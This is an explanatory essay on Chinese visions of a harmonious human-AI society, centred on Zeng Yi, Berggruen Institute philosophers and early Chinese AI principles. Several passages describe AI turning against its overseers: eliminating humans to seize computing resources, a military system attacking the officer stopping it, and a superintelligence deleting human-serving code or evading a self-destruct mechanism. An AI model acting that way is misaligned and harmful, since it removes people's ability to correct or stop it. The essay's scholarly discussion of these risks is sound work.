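# The Chinese vision of a harmonious society of humans and AI, and its ethical foundations

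## What the vision claims and who speaks for it

The harmonious society of humans and AI is a vision of the long-term future proposed by a group of Chinese scientists and philosophers. Their central claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) can be a tool, a partner or an enemy to people, and that people should prepare for it to be a partner. A partner would belong to society and follow its ethical rules, and in fuller versions of the idea, humans would also have obligations to it. The best-known advocate is Zeng Yi, a Beijing computer scientist who works on AI modelled on the brain. He calls the goal a "sustainable symbiotic society", whose members would include humans, animals, plants and "living AI". By "living AI" he means future systems that have life and some degree of consciousness, which he thinks today's systems lack.

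Two Chinese words recur in this literature. *Hexie*, harmony, means in Confucian thought an order in which different parties fit together without becoming the same; in Chinese politics it is also a slogan for social stability. *Gongsheng* means living or growing together. Translators usually render it as "symbiosis", although its philosophical sense is wider. Chinese officials use some of the same vocabulary, so readers can easily mistake what a scholar hopes for as something the government plans to do.

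Much of the argument concerns machines more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans in all cognitive abilities. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit human intentions and values. In one common method, people judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Zeng and colleagues expect this method to fail with a superintelligence, because people could no longer judge its output well enough to correct it. Researchers call the problem of aligning such a system superalignment.

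### Tool, partner or enemy

Zeng has kept the same three roles for AI for years but changed what he uses them for. His November 2020 lecture slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, listed "Tools", "Partners" and, in brackets, "Competitors/Enemies" as a global picture of how humans relate to AI. At that stage, he used the roles to describe attitudes. The same slide has the label "Most Countries in Western Society", which apparently refers to the enemy role, but Zeng cites no survey for it.

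By March 2024 Zeng had added a rough timetable. In *What Lies Ahead As We Embrace AI?* (2024), an interview with CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, he said that people will keep treating AI as a problem-solving tool for the near future, and that much later it might become a quasi-member of society, which people treat as more than a tool and expect to keep society's ethical rules. He did not say when this change might happen and gave no test for recognising it.

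In a lecture at Peking University on 5 November 2025, he said that AI may remain a convenient everyday tool, become a partner or an integral part of human society, or become an adversary, according to *Zeng Yi*, a report of the visit by his host, Yenching Academy. He said that technical progress will influence which of these happens, but that how people choose to build AI today matters more.

He calls present AI a tool because it processes information without understanding it. The 2020 slides illustrate this with Chinese food-delivery platforms, whose planning software pressed riders to match the fastest delivery times. Riders lost money when they fell behind and could die trying to keep up, but the software did not understand what speeding up meant for them. Zeng and colleagues later built on this observation, arguing that a machine can think only if its builders first give it a sense of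 self. AI's move from tool to partner therefore depends on a disputed claim about minds.

Tang Shiqi (唐士其, 2026), dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, starts from a different premise. In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问*, an essay on the questions that AI poses for the age, he holds that generative AI is best at logical thinking and already does it better than the strongest human brain. He says it lacks intuition, morality, emotion and a sense of beauty for now, and leaves open whether it always will. He rules out submission to AI and hopes it can become an assistant, a partner and a constructive critic. Both Tang and Zeng use the word "partner", but Tang's partner resembles a good colleague, and he does not argue that AI should be a member of society.

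Zeng describes AI as an enemy more concretely than AI as a partner. He suggested to the Peking University audience that an AI told to finish a huge computation no matter what might eliminate humans to monopolise the computing resources. He also described a military system that tried to attack the officer who was stopping it. He called this a true case, but the college's report gives no source, so it is weak evidence. Bostrom expresses the worry more carefully by comparing humans with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. Zeng and colleagues accept the comparison but note that gorillas have no effective way to shape human behaviour, whereas humans still have the opportunity, and in their view the duty, to shape a superintelligence.

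According to the news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026), in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, Zeng Yi told the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026 that humans must be able to control every AI system, that AI should assist people as a tool and never decide for them, and that the risk of human extinction persists. He also said that nobody will ever build a completely safe AI. These statements are compatible with the 2024 timetable, which keeps AI a tool for the short term. They are harder to reconcile with promoting AI to partner early, since a system that will never be completely safe would still need watching after it joined society.

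### The Japanese precedent

The 2024 interview points to Japan for the notion of a quasi-member. *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) is a scholarly association's code of conduct for its members. Eight of its nine articles set duties for human researchers, such as contributing to humanity, obeying the law, respecting privacy and acting fairly. Under Article 9, AI "must abide by the policies described above" in the same manner as the association's members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society".

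CGTN somewhat loosely paraphrases these policies as ethical rules written for humans, but the association wrote them for AI researchers. Under Article 5, researchers should acknowledge their responsibility for keeping AI under control. Read literally, this means an AI that qualified for membership would share that responsibility. The membership condition does not commit anyone to admitting an AI that meets it, nor does it cover what society would owe such an AI. Zeng's later charter goes further by setting out duties on both sides.

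The committee behind the guidelines had modest aims. Matsuo (2017), writing as its chair, compared Article 9 with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that govern robots in Asimov's fiction, because the article extends the researchers' guidelines to what they make. He thought many Japanese could easily imagine AI as a member of society after growing up with cartoons such as *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*, and he mentioned the European debate on legal personhood for robots. The article was meant to make people ask what being a member of society means, and the committee had no immediate plan to check research or manuscripts against the guidelines. It is a real precedent, since a national association of AI researchers put the idea of AI membership into an official text, but a limited one, since the association did so to start a discussion.

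### Human-centred and ecology-centred aims

Zeng's case for partnership also rests on a view about whom AI should benefit. Another of the 2020 slides places nine schools of thought about the purpose of AI between poles he labels "Human Centric" and "Ecology/Cosmos Centric". Among these, he associates trustworthy AI with the European Union's expert group, human-compatible AI with the University of California, Berkeley, and human-centred AI with Stanford and Japan. Listing Japan there is in some tension with using a Japanese text as the precedent for AI membership. His own entry is "Harmonious AI", which he describes as "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis".

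A human-centred aim for AI is to promote human welfare, while an ecology-centred aim also includes the good of the other living things in the larger web to which humans belong. The closest official Chinese term to "human-centred" is "people-centred", which means that AI exists to serve human beings and remains subject to them.

Zeng used ants to explain the contrast in his 2025 lecture. He said that when he asks a generative AI model about people and ants, it usually lists ways people use ants, such as medicine, an ingredient in jam or animal feed. He thinks these answers reflect the human habit of dividing the world into users and things to use. But ants, he said, have a highly organised society from which humans could learn. He also asked whether people who fear what a super AI might do to them have ever thought of protecting ants, over which they hold comparable power.

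The comparison works best as a challenge to human consistency, because people who treat every weaker creature as a resource can hardly complain if a stronger one treats them the same way. It does not show that a superintelligence would copy human conduct, or that kindness to ants would make it kinder to us. Wanting AI to serve ecology also does not settle whether it belongs in society. Zeng closed the same lecture by calling for AI as a tool that benefits both humanity and ecology, so a person can share his concern for other species and still refuse to admit machines to society. Ecologists would have to judge separately whether biological symbiosis is a good model for living with AI.

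### Zeng Yi's posts and influence

Zeng traces his career to Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which his professor screened in his first AI class at university. In the film, researchers discuss simulating a brain to build a robot that could love. Zeng told TIME (2023) that he wanted to spend his life on this, "to build a robot that can love the human species". He later worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences on systems as similar as possible to human brains, hoping they would acquire a sense of morality. His hope that a machine could be good from within, without constant supervision, therefore predates his work on superintelligence.

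He has also built institutions. Responsible AI UK's short biography, *Professor Yi Zeng*, lists him as a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, and director of a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and superalignment. By July 2026 he was listed at public appearances as a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. The 2025 paper on super co-alignment lists several of these institutes as affiliations, so their agreement is not independent support for his ideas.

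His advisory posts bring him close to government. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a list on the website of his group's brain-inspired AI project, includes these:

- the national committee on the governance of new-generation AI, under the Ministry of Science and Technology (member since 2019);
- the AI committee of China's national committee on science and technology ethics (board member since 2020);
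- expert groups at UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific organisation, and at the World Health Organization;
- the AI committee of the World Internet Conference (co-chair since 2024).

He has also served on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, and *Yi Zeng*, a profile by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists him as a non-resident senior fellow. These posts let him propose wording and argue for it in front of officials, but not make rules. His papers on living AI are not commitments by the Chinese government or the UN. Readers abroad who know him as a UN adviser or a committee member may think his philosophy has more official backing than it does.

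### Three levels of authority

Chinese statements about humans and AI carry very different weight depending on who issues them. Scholars' proposals, such as the super co-alignment paper, do not bind anyone, including officials. That paper, which has sixteen authors, calls for humans and living AI to shape shared values together.

Principles from expert committees carry more weight because the state sets up the committees and publishes the results, but they are only recommendations. The national committee on which Zeng sits issued the Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence in June 2019. In *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management*, an article for the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, Zeng (2026) wrote that "China issued" them. The phrase is defensible, but it doesn't distinguish a committee's advice from a government order.

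Binding rules and the speeches of top leaders have the most authority. Rules create obligations, as with the trial measures on the ethics review of AI technology that the government issued in April 2026. Officials are expected to follow the line set in a leader's speech, even though it is not law. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" and called for AI that is secure and controllable, as Lin and Chen (2026) report in *From digital to embodied intelligence*.

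The word "partner" now appears at the official level too. People's Daily's *AI partnership for a brighter future* (2026) takes its title from the theme of the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi spoke. The slogan is ambiguous, since the partners could be countries or machines. In an article for *Global Times*, Zeng reads it both ways. He first takes it as a call for countries to coordinate the development and safety of AI, then says it raises a deeper question, whether AI can become a genuine partner for humanity, which he leaves open. His article praises China's "people-centered value system" and does not mention living AI.

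## Chinese philosophers on harmony, interdependence and AI

The words "harmony" and *gongsheng* are far older than AI. Zeng was one of the scientists who discussed with philosophers what these ideas might mean for machines. The discussions began in late 2017 at the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank with a base at Peking University. The organisers asked specialists in Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism how technology is changing human nature, what rules should govern relations between people and machines, which values, if any, AI should learn, and where Chinese philosophy should go next. The participants disagreed, sometimes sharply, about whether a machine could be a companion.

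### The two books

The first book from this programme has two rather different editions. Citic Press published the Chinese edition in March 2020 with essays by 17 thinkers, according to the Berggruen Institute's press release *Intelligence and Wisdom*. The English edition, Song (2021), *Intelligence and Wisdom*, has nine authors besides its editor, Song Bing, a former lawyer and banker who directs the China Center. Eight of them also wrote for the Chinese edition, and the new author is Roger Ames, a Western scholar of Confucianism.

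The nine contributors missing from the English edition include Zeng and He Huaihong, a Peking University philosopher who wants machines to remain things. The Chinese title of Zeng's essay, 构建人类与人工智能和谐共生社会 (roughly "building a society of humans and AI in harmonious *gongsheng*"), joins his two key words. Readers who know the project only in English therefore miss its most committed advocate of partnership and one of its critics.

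The second book, Song and Zhan (2024), *Gongsheng Across Contexts*, grew out of three workshops in a project that the Berggruen Institute launched in August 2021. Its contributors come from China and Japan. The book is mainly about planetary risk, not AI, though the human-machine relationship is among its keywords.

### Gongsheng as co-becoming

Chinese biologists use *gongsheng* for symbiosis, and Japanese biologists use *kyōsei*. Song and Zhan trace both words from biology into philosophy, society and politics. *The Philosophy Of Co-Becoming*, an essay in the institute's magazine, Noema, also starts from the biological concept. The introduction to Song and Zhan's book, whose headings appear in a library record, also covers symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms merge into a new kind. For example, the structures that supply energy inside human cells descend from bacteria that once lived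 on their own.

This helps explain why the editors translate *gongsheng* as "co-becoming", in which each party becomes what it is partly through the other. "Coexistence" suggests two already formed parties that happen to share a place.

The idea describes AI fairly well. Developers train AI systems on human writing and human judgements, and people who use the systems change how they write, study and work. But a parasite and its host also shape each other, and people have changed along with writing, clocks and cars without treating any of them as members of society. To argue from mutual influence to partnership, an advocate must also say which kinds of influence are good. These philosophers most often propose harmony as the value for judging this.

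### Harmony without sameness

The usual source on harmony is *Analects* 13.23, from the collected sayings of Confucius. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) translates it as "The noble man is in harmony but does not conform". The passage contrasts the noble man (*junzi*), a person of cultivated moral character, with the mean man, who conforms but is not in harmony.

Di Toro relies on the philosopher Li Chenyang, who describes harmony as a continuing process in which different parties adjust to one another and settle their conflicts creatively, which takes tension as well as coordination. Li contrasts this with Plato's idea of harmony, in which the order exists in advance. The *Zuo Commentary*, an ancient Chinese chronicle, illustrates harmony with the example of soup. A cook balances water, vinegar, salt and fish, and nobody would eat a soup made by adding water to water.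 Likewise, a good minister tells the ruler what is wrong with a plan.

Applied to AI, the argument is that humans and AI, though very different, can form a good order without becoming alike, because such an order needs parties that differ and correct one another. People should therefore aim for harmony with AI, not sameness. Liu JeeLoo, whom Di Toro also cites, adds that robots could keep the ethical diversity found among people. Song pairs harmony with compassion and wants both values to be broad enough to cover even "conscious" machines, if these ever exist.

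It is difficult to treat AI as a party to harmony in the sense of the *Analects*, where the one who harmonises is a person with a moral character. Di Toro recognises this and suggests that both humans and machines should draw on the ideal of the *junzi*, with programmers giving AI some form of moral instruction. She cites *Analects* 2.12, "The noble man is not a tool". But Confucius was warning people not to become tools, which does not imply that a tool can become noble. His word for tool, *qi*, is also the second half of *jiqi*, the modern Chinese word for machine.

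The soup analogy raises a related problem, because the cook decides how to combine the ingredients. Harmony can describe tools that a person has arranged well as well as a society of equals. The passage gives a good reason to build AI that contradicts its users when they are wrong, much like the constructive critic Tang hopes for, but it doesn't give a reason to make that AI a member of society.

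In his 2020 slides, Zeng traces harmony to Confucius and extends it from the self, family and government to races and countries, and then to humans and AI. He compares it to the Japanese *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which he summarises as "I am because we are". The comparison with *wa* is awkward because he defines it as including "conformity within a social group", which *Analects* 13.23 contrasts with harmony. He seems aware of the problem, because he adds, "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" He does not use either idea to argue for a view about AI. At most, the comparisons suggest that thinking of people through their relationships is not unique to China.

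### Kinship with all things

A more ambitious argument starts from the unity of heaven and humanity, where "heaven" means the order of the cosmos. The *Book of Changes*, an ancient classic that both Confucians and Daoists claim as their own, places human beings between heaven and earth. Humans depend on the cosmic order and can help it bring forth life. In his short text the "Western Inscription", the Confucian scholar Zhang Zai (1020–1077) put this in family terms, with heaven as his father, earth as his mother, all people as his siblings and all things as his companions.

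The title of Yao Zhongqiu's essay in the Chinese edition, 人工智能，吾与也 ("artificial intelligence is my companion"), adapts the last of these lines, Zhang Zai's 物吾与也 ("things are my companions"). The Berggruen Institute translated the title as "Artificial Intelligence, Human beings and Things", so English readers miss the allusion.

In full, the argument has four premises: everything comes from heaven and earth; things with a common origin are kin; people owe their kin care in proportion to closeness; and AI also comes from heaven and earth, since natural beings make it out of natural materials. The conclusion is that people owe AI some care.

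The premise about AI is the weakest, because "comes from heaven and earth" can mean two things. If it means only that AI consists of the same matter as everything else, the premise is true but gives AI no special claim to kinship, since it applies equally to every other object. If it means that AI grew out of nature's own process of producing life, the claim to kinship is stronger but the premise is doubtful, because engineers built AI. Several contributors to Song's volume draw the opposite lesson from unity with nature, treating the artificial character of AI as a reason for restraint.

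Still, Confucian concern does include artefacts to some degree. Wang Yangming (1472–1529), whom Zeng's group later brings into its work on alignment, held that a humane person feels alarm for a child about to fall into a well, cannot bear the cries of frightened animals, pities broken plants and even regrets smashed tiles. Kinship can therefore extend to human-made things such as tiles, but for things so distant from us it amounts to regret at needless destruction. Such regret would be a reason not to destroy a machine for fun, but it would not support a right to exist or a place in society.

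Li Chenyang argues for giving AI more moral consideration, using three grades of concern distinguished by the Confucian philosopher Mencius: affection for one's family, humane care for people, and a sparing, appreciative attitude to things. Li places AI at least among things, and would treat some systems more like people if they can make ethically significant decisions. He thinks this approach suits Confucians better than Kantians, who must either admit a being to the moral community as a full equal or exclude it.

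Li's case for promotion is weak, although grades do make the question easier to handle. He concedes that machines have no life of their own and cannot suffer unless people make them able to, so his case rests almost entirely on their intelligence and their capacity to decide. His two rules for advanced AI also weigh against promotion. Its main goal must be to benefit humanity, and its conduct must follow rules based on that goal. Such a machine may pursue its own benefit only as far as these rules allow. We don't define a fellow citizen's purpose this way, so the being Li describes looks more like a well-treated servant.

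Yang Tongjin (杨通进, 2020), in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展*, extends ideas from environmental ethics to robots. He describes moral progress as the expansion of moral concern from family to clan, nation and all of humanity, and then to animals, plants and nature as a whole. Environmental ethicists made the later steps possible by distinguishing moral agents, who can have duties, from moral patients, to whom others can owe duties. Yang sees robot ethics as the next stage, in which robots count as moral patients and some social robots also count as moral agents.

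However, people extended the circle to animals because animals suffer, and to plants because plants are alive. Including a robot that neither suffers nor lives would require a different reason, since the circle's earlier growth does not justify extending it again.

### Daoist equality and Buddhist interdependence

Daoists start from the view that humans do not rank above other beings. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic from around the fourth century BC, the speaker says that heaven and earth came into being together with him, and that all things are one with him. From the standpoint of the Dao, the way of the cosmos, no creature is noble or base. The argument is that if humans never held the top place, they lose nothing that was theirs when cleverer AI arrives, and they can learn to live with it.

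Gai Fei, who writes on Daoist religion, speculates that a superintelligence might be a new, digital kind of immortal. According to Big Think, she points out that Daoist alchemists rejected a plant-based diet and swallowed crystals and metals, hoping to acquire a metallic body. This suggests that at least some Daoists did not prefer flesh to other materials.

But a person who gives up the top rank can still have every reason to fear a stronger being, just as a deer has reason to fear a tiger even though the two are equal in the Dao. In a well-known story from the same book, an old gardener waters his plots by carrying a jar to and from the well. When a disciple of Confucius tells him about a device that would do many days' work in one, he replies that clever devices lead to clever schemes and then to a scheming mind, and that he would be ashamed to use one. Li answers that the gardener is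 right only if simplicity is essential to being human. Li denies that it is, though many Daoists would not.

Robin Wang is more careful in *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?* (2021). She starts from the fact that AI is already part of everyday life and judges it by its effect on people. For her, a Daoist can welcome AI if it brings people closer to nature and to one another, but AI that estranges them from the natural world goes against the Dao. This standard is sensible, but it could apply just as well to a tool.

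The Buddhist idea closest to *gongsheng* is dependent arising, the doctrine that everything comes about when its conditions are present and ends when they cease, so nothing exists by itself. On this view, people have no fixed inner self. This implies that a person and an AI system both depend on countless conditions, and that a permanent human essence cannot distinguish them. Because they are connected, harm to one can spread to the other, and people should build and use AI with compassion.

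Most of this is acceptable on Buddhist premises, but it doesn't make AI an object of compassion. Dependent arising applies to a sandcastle as much as to a child, whereas compassion is a response to suffering, and whether AI can suffer is a separate question. Some East Asian Buddhists hold that even insentient things such as grass have Buddha-nature, the potential for awakening. Big Think links this view to AI, and if the link holds, AI would have the same standing as grass.

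Liu Fenghe, who wrote the Buddhist chapter in the English edition, argues that machines cannot be conscious. He sees consciousness as a manifestation of Being, the common source of all things, and holds that human consciousness cannot create another consciousness. An essay published by Georgetown University's Berkley Center similarly describes AI as an imitation of the human brain and raises the question of whether it could ever attain *prajñā*, insight into ultimate reality. Liu thinks people should work on their own awakening before they worry about giving values to machines.

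### Roles and consciousness

Confucians often describe a person through relationships, as a daughter, a teacher or a neighbour. If relationships make the person, it seems that an AI system able to stand in relationships could have a social role whether or not it is conscious. In this spirit, Song proposes judging AI by how well it fits into a family or community. She takes up a test suggested by the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2018, in which a machine has to work as a home carer and help a person live independently and with dignity.

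A machine could pass that test without holding a role in the full Confucian sense. In *Analects* 2.7, Confucius complains that people now call a son filial if he feeds his parents. But people feed their dogs and horses too, he says, and without reverence there is no difference. By this standard, reliably feeding an old man would not be enough to make a robot filial.

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, reads Confucius as saying that a human organism becomes a person by recognising other people as persons. The recognition has to be mutual, so a machine that its owner loves as a friend has at most half of what it needs to be a person.

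Newborn babies and people with severe dementia may recognise nobody and still belong to their families. Defenders of AI roles could fairly cite them in reply to Zhao's formula, but these people belong through birth and a shared past, and a machine has neither. The relational view can give AI a function in a household, but it also gives people a strong reason to ask how that function affects the household.

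Zhao argues that if machines provide every service, people will no longer need one another and will lose interest in one another. A person who exists through relationships would lose more from this than the self-sufficient individual described in much Western philosophy.

### Zhao Tingyang on machines with a self

Zhao's main objection is to what AI might become, and in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019) he argues that the danger lies in self-consciousness rather than ability. AlphaGo Zero, which outplays every human at the board game Go, threatens nobody in his view because it cannot question the rules it works under. He thinks a system becomes a threat when it can reflect on itself as a whole and remake itself with new rules, especially if it can also invent a language as powerful as ours. Jeffrey Ding, who introduced Zhao's ideas to many English readers, compared him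 with Nick Bostrom in the title of a newsletter issue, *The Bostrom of China?*

He then argues against the goal Zeng has pursued since his student days, a machine with feelings and morals. Zhao thinks AI would be "most dangerous" if it learned human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility comes from them. People disagree about values, so an AI that adopted one set would oppose those who hold another. A superintelligence with a will of its own would also have no reason to keep a code that serves humans at its expense, and would probably delete it as people delete a virus. Zhao would prefer a mind with no desires, which he compares to the Buddhist idea of Buddha-nature and to a line in the Daoist *Zhuangzi*, "I have lost myself".

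Zhao treats the *Book of Changes* in the same way. Its term *shengsheng*, life producing life, contains the same *sheng* as *gongsheng*. He takes it to mean that every human invention should serve the continuation of life, and concludes that nobody should develop a technology that could destroy the species or civilisation. Before asking how humans and AI can grow together, as advocates of *gongsheng* do, Zhao asks whether one of them might end the other's growth.

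Ding lists Zhao's demanding conditions for safety: nearly unlimited energy, so that humans and machines do not compete for it; a self-destruct mechanism that goes off if an AI tries to change its own program; and a new world political order, which Zhao calls *tianxia*, "all under heaven". Zhao has doubts about the self-destruct mechanism. A clever enough AI might get around it, and people might by then depend on the AI so heavily that destroying it would be a catastrophe. The only safe course he sees is to ban all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself.

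Parts of this argument are out of date. Zhao wrote that a machine asked for the last digit of pi would go on calculating forever, but an ordinary chatbot today answers that there is no last digit. Programs can already read and rewrite their own code, so the self-reflection he fears must involve more than that, and he gives no test for it. The claim that a mind without desires would be harmless is also doubtful. A system that does anything useful has to favour some outcomes over others, and the AI in Zeng's example, which eliminates people to finish a computation, would not need self-awareness to do so.

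Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a similar point in a 2026 book on superintelligence. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he sees an AI's autonomous logic, not malice, as the greatest threat, and thinks that even an AI aligned with human values could do enormous damage by carrying out human goals without limit.

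Yang nevertheless draws a conclusion closer to Zeng's. In 2025 he told Xinmin Weekly that people should treat humanoid robots as a "potential other" and not merely as tools, and that the robots should have firm ethical settings but some room to learn unsupervised. The book proposes a contract of mutual benefit between humans and superintelligence, in place of mastery or hostility. A contract does not require kinship, so it avoids the problem of artefacts, but it depends on the superintelligence keeping its word when it is strong enough to break it, which Zhao doubts. Zhao still recommended the book, but warned that every response "may prove ineffective", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

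### Keeping machines as things

He Huaihong's objection is about how to classify intelligent machines, which he wants to keep in the category of things. *Man-object, Interpersonal and Man-machine Relationships* (He and Zhuang 2019) treats people's relations with objects, with one another and with machines as three separate matters. On this view, a machine that talks like a person would still not enter the relations that people have with one another. Calling it a thing does not make it harmless, however, and the article lists "non-violence" among its keywords.

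Critics can fairly object that if a machine did come to feel, treating it as a thing would be cruel, whatever people called it. The position is more persuasive as advice about what to build. If people make only machines that can neither suffer nor want anything, they can keep treating machines as things without wronging anyone. This advice conflicts directly with the plan to create living AI.

As a Confucian, Gan Chunsong fears that AI and biotechnology will disturb birth and family life, on which Confucian society rests. He also fears that conscious robots will set their own goals and use their superior strength to defend them. If such robots come anyway, he wants them to be capable of family affection. The Berggruen Institute reports that Confucian scholars seemed "the most alarmed" of the participants, particularly about machines in close relationships and elderly care. Li uses graded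 care to give AI a place at the bottom with room to rise, but graded care also explains this alarm. It puts parents and children first, so a machine that takes over their duties to one another damages the relationship that Confucians value most.

*Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence* is the most categorical in excluding AI, arguing that human relationships and ethical order are "exclusive" to mankind and that even a super AI would not change this. In its account, robots may take part in ethical life through preset programs, but they cannot explain their actions or bear responsibility, so humans bear all of it. This view of responsibility is attractive because it stops a company from blaming its product. The argument for exclusion is weaker, because it rests partly on abilities that robots lack but might acquire. Cheng (2019), in *From A Man-Machine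 Relationship to Inter Human Relations*, denies that human supremacy is self-evident and suggests that people could avoid replacement by evolving further, developing alongside machines or merging with them.

### One Chinese philosophy or several

So much disagreement raises the question of what "Chinese philosophy" means in these debates. According to the publisher's description of Song's volume, Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism "invariably" reflect views that do not centre on humans, and none gives humanity a supreme position. The description adds that this has led to much less panic about AI in China than in the West.

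The first claim is too strong. Xunzi, one of the founders of Confucian thought, ranked fire and water below plants, plants below animals, and animals below humans. He called humans the most precious beings under heaven because they alone have a sense of what is right. A set of invited essays can't establish the claim about panic, and the institute's own remark about alarmed Confucians is evidence against it.

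The labels can also mislead. Di Toro notes that "Confucianism" is a misleading name for a tradition that its followers have reformulated many times, most deeply from the eleventh century onwards. A line from the *Analects*, for example, is about 1,500 years older than one from Zhang Zai. Two of the nine authors whom the publisher calls "leading Chinese philosophers", Ames and Stephen Angle, are Westerners who study Chinese thought. The debate in China also extends beyond the Berggruen circle. *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (Hou 侯乃禎, 2022), a survey of Chinese AI ethics from 2017 to early 2021, covers disputes over whether AI is or could become a subject, and over Liu JeeLoo's Confucian ethics for robots.

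Song can fairly reply that she chose contributors who contradict one another and that her introduction reports their disagreements. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, she limits the claim about calm to "some Chinese philosophers", which the essays support. She can also say that philosophers may share a starting point and still disagree about where it leads, as Western philosophers do about individual rights. In her slides for a lecture at the University of Tokyo, she presents that starting point as "metaphysical oneness", the idea that all beings belong to a single whole. Even Zhao and Gan, who fear conscious machines, think of people first as members of a larger order and then as separate individuals.

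These replies are a better defense of the book than of some of its uses. Zhao starts from the same classics as Yao but concludes that people should never build a self-aware machine, so the classics do not settle the matter. Someone who wants AI as a partner has to rely on the particular arguments of Li, Yao or Zeng.

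## Harmony in the first Chinese AI principles, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, harmony moved from philosophical discussion into official lists of AI principles. Zeng contributed to all five of the texts compared here. The word's meaning narrowed from a relationship between humans and AI in 2018 to AI that serves people and stays under their control in the later national texts.

| Text | Who issued it | Force | How AI appears |
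|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (2018) | Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Scholars' proposal | One side of a relationship with humans |
| Beijing AI Principles (May 2019) | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with universities, institutes and firms | Voluntary | Something people build, use and govern |
| Governance Principles (June 2019) | National expert committee under the science ministry | Recommendation | A technology that serves human civilisation |
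| Ethical Norms (September 2021) | The same committee | Recommendation | A technology under human control, for which humans answer |
| Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (November 2021) | UNESCO's member states | Not binding, but states report on their progress | A technology that should have no legal personality |

### A society of humans and AI

Zeng's Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles deal mainly with how people and AI agents treat each other, including whether they can feel empathy. Most AI ethics at the time was about making machines serve people better and earn their trust. Zeng's group thought this was only part of the subject, and that the real question was "how to construct the harmony Human-AI society". Because a society is made up of members, this aim treats AI as a member, which the later Chinese texts do not.

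The group explained its reasons in a survey, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), which compared 27 sets of AI principles from governments, companies, universities and other non-government bodies. The researchers chose keywords for ten topics, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and added words that a language model rated as close in meaning. They then checked which topics each text mentioned. Zeng's own principles covered eight of the ten topics, tying for seventh place, but ranked sixteenth by keyword count because they went into little detail.

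Neither harmony nor nature was among the ten topics, so these rankings are not evidence for harmony. Zeng and colleagues argued for harmony in the survey's recommendations. They objected that existing principles were mostly human-centred and left out the coming transformation of human society. They wanted future principles to consider "both human and future AI as cognitive living systems".

This was unusual among the texts in the survey. The engineers' association IEEE recommended that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous systems should not have rights equal to human rights and should always be subordinate to human judgment. IBM did not expect its systems to become conscious. The Montreal Declaration came closest to Zeng's view, because it promoted the well-being of every creature able to feel. Unlike Zeng's recommendation, it included a test for deciding whose interests count.

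### Two sets of principles in 2019

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019, with Zeng as lead drafter. The principles, which the drafters called an "initiative", are voluntary. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed them. The alliance included firms like Baidu, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019). TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) described the document as bland on the surface but as moving the global discussion forward.

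Seven of the fifteen principles concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance. They emphasize nature as well as society. AI should promote "the sustainable development of nature and society" and the well-being of both society and ecology. The last principle calls for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, which Zeng and colleagues had found missing from most earlier texts. This research is meant to ensure that AI always benefits "society and nature".

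The harmony here, however, is among human institutions rather than between humans and AI. Under the governance principle "Harmony and Cooperation", disciplines, organisations and regions should work together and avoid a malicious AI race. The principle uses Zeng's phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis" for the philosophy behind this cooperation. Another principle, "For Humanity", requires research and development to serve human beings. All the duties fall on the people who develop, use or govern AI.

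The national text followed three weeks later. The science ministry had set up an expert committee in March to advise on AI governance. According to New America's *Translation*, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the committee, and its members included Zeng and representatives of the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii. The committee collected suggestions online and consulted experts before publishing eight principles on 17 June 2019.

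Sources differ on how official the principles are. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, calls them "aspirational" in its entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but also lists them as enacted by the central government. Zhang's *New principles in place for future AI growth* (2019) describes them as a framework for scientists and lawmakers. Zhang's description is more accurate, since the committee can only make recommendations.

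The first principle is harmony and friendliness. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), it has three parts:

- AI development should aim at the common well-being of humanity.
- It should conform to human values and ethics, "promote human-machine harmony", and serve the progress of human civilisation.
- It should rest on safeguarding the security of society and respecting human rights, and should avoid misuse and prohibit abuse.

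The text therefore still includes harmony between people and machines, but in the middle of a list of things that AI should do for people. The committee gave machines neither interests of their own nor duties, whereas the Japanese guidelines of 2017 had required AI to follow the researchers' code. The sixth principle requires developers, users and other people involved to obey the law and discipline themselves.

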